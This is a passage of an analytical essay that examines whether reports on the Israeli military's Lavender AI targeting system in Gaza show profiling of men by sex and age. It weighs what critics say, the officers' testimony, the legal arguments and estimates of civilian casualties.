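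The complaint about missing details applies less to the 2024 article, which gave dates and places for the strikes on Farhat and Nofal. Outsiders can confirm that such strikes happened, count the destroyed buildings on satellite images and interview survivors, but they cannot see how many deaths the commander expected or why an officer decided the target was a militant. A voice check leaves no physical evidence. When the Guardian put the film online on 7 December 2026, the IDF had still not released casualty figures for the disputed strikes or said how often officers overrode the AI tools' recommendations.

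## Do the reports show profiling by sex and age?

Most organisations that cite the Lavender reports object to weak human oversight, discrimination against Palestinians or the number of civilians killed, and do not accuse the Israeli military of profiling people by sex or age. The accusation of profiling by sex comes mainly from feminist disarmament advocates and scholars of war and technology, who base it almost entirely on the sex check.

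### Who says what

Ray Acheson (2025) makes the accusation most directly in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*. Speaking at a UN event as director of Reaching Critical Will, Acheson said that the only human supervision of the targeting systems was checking that the target was male. Acheson also called the "categorisation of all men as 'terrorists' or militants" an act of gender-based violence.

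Abraham does not report any such categorisation. Lavender reportedly marked up to 37,000 people. Assuming Gaza had about 550,000 adult men, more than nine in ten were not on the list, even if everyone on it was a man. The procedure the officers described also applied only to junior suspects.

In *Militarising Artificial Intelligence*, a brief for the Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy in Berlin, Provan (2025) writes that the American "all military-age males" approach has "also been documented in Gaza". The brief's only evidence is the sex check. But the American phrase described how officials counted men who were already dead, whereas the Israeli officers were checking particular people the software had marked. None of the officers mentioned checking age, so their testimony doesn't support the "military-age" part.

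Elke Schwarz is more tentative in *Gaza war*. The article says that developers train systems like Lavender to produce a profile of a Hamas operative, and that the training material "could be data about gender, age, appearance" and several other things. This lists possible training data, but it could easily be quoted as a description of Lavender. Schwarz then goes further and writes that one of Lavender's key equations seems to have been "male equals militant", but acknowledges that outsiders can hardly verify how the system works.

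Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher writing in Opinio Juris, gives a similar list of attributes for a crude, imagined model: "fighting aged", "male" and connected to someone in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus. He argues that killing a person on that basis alone would be criminal. The list is easy to misread as a description of the real system, whose parameters, he says, nobody outside knows.

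Other critics make different complaints. In *Use of Lavender data processing system in Gaza*, Stop Killer Robots accepts that Lavender is not an autonomous weapon but objects to the loss of meaningful human control and to "digital dehumanisation", the reduction of people to data points. The features it lists are all behavioural, such as communication patterns and frequent changes of address. Human Rights Watch objects that the scoring involves a lot of guesswork and reverses the legal presumption that people are civilians. It also raises the possibility of bias, but against Palestinians as a group, including women.

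In April 2024 five independent experts appointed by the United Nations commented on the reports, beginning with the words "If proven true". They were mainly concerned about reduced human diligence and the bombing of family homes at night with unguided bombs. They did not mention the sex or age of the people marked, although one of them holds the UN mandate on violence against women and girls.

Francesca Albanese (2024), another of the five, had come closer to the subject a few weeks earlier in *Anatomy of a genocide*. According to Al Jazeera's *UN expert accuses Israel of ‘genocide’ in Gaza*, she said that women and children made up more than 70 percent of recorded deaths, and that Israel had failed to prove that the remaining 30 percent, the adult men, were active Hamas fighters. Israel rejected the report. Her argument is about who has to prove whether a dead man was a fighter, and it would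 apply equally if Israel had used no software.

The UN Commission of Inquiry's *More than a human can bear* (2025), published a year later, contains the UN's strongest finding about the treatment of men. It concluded that Israeli forces had persecuted Palestinian men and boys through forced public stripping, filmed humiliation and sexualised torture. This finding concerns how soldiers and guards treated men and boys in their power, and is not evidence about how officers chose targets for air strikes. The report's conclusions do not mention AI targeting.

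*Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, by Blanchard and Bruun (2024) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, uses a more precise term for the alleged wrong, "proxy discrimination", which occurs when a system uses a factor such as age, gender or race to stand in for something like combatant status. The paper describes a general risk and does not say that Lavender does this.

### The argument in four steps

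For the reports to support the charge, four claims have to be true:

1. The military marked people for attack by matching them to a profile.
2. The profile used sex or age, either in the software or in the human check.
3. This exposed civilian men to attack on too little evidence.
4. Automation reproduced the practice or made it worse.

### Did the military use a profile?

Critics of the reporting point out that most of it depends on anonymous officers. Cox, a former military lawyer, warned scholars in a reply to Elliott in Opinio Juris to treat stories built on unnamed sources with extreme caution. But Colonel Yoav spoke publicly about software for ranking people, and that is enough to show that the military had some kind of profile, whether or not the software was Lavender.

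It is harder to show that this was a target profile. The IDF says that an analyst examines each person independently. If so, the score only determines whom the analyst looks at, as a tip-off would. The profile becomes a reason to attack only if officers stopped examining people this way, as Abraham's sources say they did with junior suspects.

Using a profile isn't necessarily wrong, either. Bruun and Bo, writing for the Red Cross's law and policy blog in 2025, note that an army facing fighters without uniforms has to rely on assumptions about how they behave. They warn that innocent people may behave the same way, and give the example of a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status when migrant workers commonly use them too.

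### Did the profile use sex or age?

There is no public evidence that Lavender itself used sex or age. Andersin writes that the system's exact inputs are unknown and suggests they may include facial recognition, which the Israeli military reportedly uses in Gaza. Some facial recognition programs can classify a face by gender, but Andersin suggests the military uses the technology to find people already in its database, which does not require guessing anyone's sex.

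If the officers' account is accurate, the human check did use sex, but it could only remove people from the list, so nobody was added for having a male voice. The officers assumed that every fighter is a man. The charge that "male equals militant" also requires the converse, that every man is a fighter. No officer described believing that, and an army that believed it would have had little need for Lavender to pick out 37,000 people.

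Still, a characteristic is part of a target profile even if it can only rule people out. If a man and a woman had equally high scores, the army would, by the officers' account, treat the woman as a probable mistake and the man as a target. Sex therefore affected whom the army would attack, though in a narrower way than Acheson and Schwarz suggest.

Lavender's list reportedly had no minimum age. If the testimony is right, the army may have paid too little attention to age, rather than using it to select targets.

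### How much does being male prove?

Suppose Gaza had 550,000 adult men and 35,000 fighters, all of them among those men. Fighters would then make up about 1.5 percent of the 2.3 million residents and 6 percent of the adult men. The UN Commission of Inquiry estimates that the armed groups had between 20,000 and 40,000 members before the war, which would be between 4 and 7 percent of the adult men.

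A woman is therefore almost certainly not a fighter, so her sex is a good reason to take her off the list. Knowing that a person is a man raises the chance that he is a fighter from 1.5 percent to only 6 percent. That is a poor reason to confirm him as a target, since about 15 men in 16 are civilians. Adding age helps only a little. If all 35,000 fighters were among 350,000 men aged 18 to 40, another invented figure, nine in ten of those men would still be civilians.

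The sex check came after Lavender's score and was not applied to random residents, so it should be judged by how much it added to the existing evidence. In the example, all the fighters and about 23 percent of civilians are men, so being a man multiplies the odds of being a fighter by about 4.4. If other evidence had already put the chance that someone was a fighter at 50 percent, learning that the person was a man would raise it to about 81 percent.

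That calculation works only if the other evidence turns up equally often among civilian men and civilian women. If that evidence mostly picks out men, the list will already be nearly all male, and hearing a male voice will add almost no information. An officer who hears one man after another may think he is confirming targets while learning very little about any of them.

### Did this expose civilian men on too little evidence?

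The army could reply that it never attacked anyone for being male. It could say that it attacked people with high scores, after a hand-checked sample had suggested that the scores were right about 90 percent of the time, and that the sex check removed some of the mistakes. This is a good defense of the sex check itself, because dropping it and changing nothing else would have left the civilian men on the list and added the wrongly marked women.

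The better complaint is that officers left out other checks. If a civilian man and a civilian woman each used a phone that once belonged to a militant, and Lavender marked both, a voice check might save the woman. It could not show that the man was a civilian. For that, someone would have to find out who owned the phone. Civilian men therefore bore most of the risk from the missing verification, because the one quick check could not help them.

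The IDF denies that verification was missing. But The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* cites a 2023 Middle East Eye report in which an Israeli intelligence official said it was "not feasible at all" for people to check each target that AI produced. That remark gives some support to another outlet's account of hurried reviews, although it includes no mention of sex.

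The reports do not make clear how many civilian men died this way, because they do not give the number of people marked by Lavender who were then attacked. Provan's brief states that Israel had attacked over 25,000 of the 37,000 by December 2023. But it cites a 2023 article for this figure, published before Lavender became public, so the figure almost certainly does not refer to people on Lavender's list. It may cover targets of all kinds.

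There is also a legal question whether treating men and women differently is itself unlawful. The laws of war prohibit "adverse distinction", meaning discrimination on grounds such as race, religion or sex. Bruun and Bo say this ban clearly protects people in a force's power, such as detainees, but that it is less clear whether it covers targeting. Even if it does, the army could say it had a factual reason for excluding women, provided the armed wings really were all male. The rules on distinction and precautions are a firmer basis for the complaint, because they require attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, whatever the target's sex.

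Provan argues that militarised ideas of masculinity make "male bodies expendable", but in the reported strikes on family homes, the Israeli military treated the women and children inside as expendable too. A theory based only on the presumption that men are fighters leaves out much of the reported harm.

### Did automation make it worse?

The sex check was a human procedure in which an officer listened to a voice and decided that it was enough. Nobody has reported that Lavender prompted him to do this. Automation may have encouraged the decision indirectly. Provan cites research by Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output. The research found that people under stress and time pressure are more likely to defer to machines, even when they have contradictory information.

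Armies can also presume that men are fighters without using software, and the closest Israeli parallel to the American counting method appears to have involved soldiers' reports rather than AI. Common Dreams' *Classified IDF Intel Reveals 83% of Palestinians Killed in Gaza Are Civilians* (2025) describes a battalion in Rafah that killed around 100 Palestinians and recorded all of them as terrorists, although an officer from the unit later testified that all but two were unarmed. An intelligence source quoted in the same article said that people "are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death." He said that if he had believed the brigade, he would have concluded that the army had killed 200 percent of the Hamas operatives in the area.

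Downey (2025) argues in *The alibi of AI* that using AI in targeting helps to excuse the political choices behind prolonged wars. Blaming an algorithm for the sex check could similarly draw attention away from the commanders who reportedly decided that officers did not need to check anything else.

The best argument against automation is that it increases the number of suspects. Bruun and Bo accept that bias in military decisions is old, but argue that AI increases the speed and scale of those decisions and makes them harder to examine. This fits B.'s statement that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. Without a way to produce names in bulk, officers would have had far fewer junior suspects to approve after a few seconds of listening.

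Not all of the speed of the strikes came from Lavender. Elliott calculates in Opinio Juris that the air force hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign, or about 36 an hour. The officers said that the automatic use of Lavender's lists began about two weeks into the war, so the army had reached this pace before then, possibly with help from the Gospel and from targets it had prepared earlier. Cox argues in reply that using technology in targeting can improve results and reduce harm to civilians. Testing that would require comparing Lavender with analysts doing the same job without it, but Abraham's article gives only the officers' 10 percent error rate for Lavender and no rate for analysts working alone.

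The testimony therefore suggests that automation let the army apply a minimal check to many more people, but it does not show that the software made the army more biased against men.

### What the casualty figures can show

In August 2025, Abraham and Emma Graham-Harrison of the Guardian reported on a classified Israeli military intelligence database. According to Common Dreams' summary, by May 2025 the database listed 8,900 named members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as dead or probably dead, when Gaza's health ministry had counted 52,928 deaths. The named fighters were about 17 percent of the total, so the journalists concluded that at least 83 percent of the dead were civilians. The IDF confirmed that the database existed but said the article's figures were incorrect, without explaining how.

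The 83 percent figure depends on the database including nearly every fighter the army had killed. Some fighters may have died without Israeli intelligence identifying them, which would make the true civilian share lower. The true share could also be higher, because if the army wrongly classed a civil defence worker as an operative and then killed him, the database would probably list him as a dead fighter. Mistakes of this kind matter most to the profiling charge, and they could be hidden among the 8,900 names.

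Counts by sex and age have other limitations. According to the UN Commission of Inquiry, Gaza had identified 40,717 of the dead by January 2025, and about 24,000 of them, or 59 percent, were women, children or older people. That leaves about 16,700 non-elderly men. Informed Comment (2025), a blog that discussed the commission's report, points out that Israel's claim to have killed 17,000 militants would require practically every adult man killed to have been a militant. This is a good reason to doubt Israel's number, although the identified total may omit some dead fighters.

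The commission itself estimated that between 6,000 and 14,000 fighters had died, and cited another estimate of 8,500. The table shows what each number would imply if all the dead fighters were among the 16,700 identified men:

| Fighters killed | Civilian men killed | Men as a share of civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 10,700 | 31% |
| 8,500 | 8,200 | 26% |
| 14,000 | 2,700 | 10% |

In the earlier example, adult men made up about 23 percent of Gaza's civilians, or slightly less without older men. Civilian men died more often than their share of the population would predict if the lowest estimate of fighters killed is right, but less often if the highest is right, so the figures cannot establish whether they faced a higher risk. The commission also based its estimate on American intelligence from May 2024, eight months before the count of the dead, and more fighters may have been killed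 by then.

A higher death rate among civilian men still wouldn't prove profiling. Men may have been more likely to stay behind in evacuated areas, search for food or dig survivors out of rubble. The death totals also combine air strikes, artillery and shootings over many months, whereas E. said the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only a week or two.

Strikes on homes make the totals even harder to interpret. A. said that most of the people killed in these strikes were women and children. If an army chose every target because he was a man and bombed him at home, most of the dead could still be women and children.
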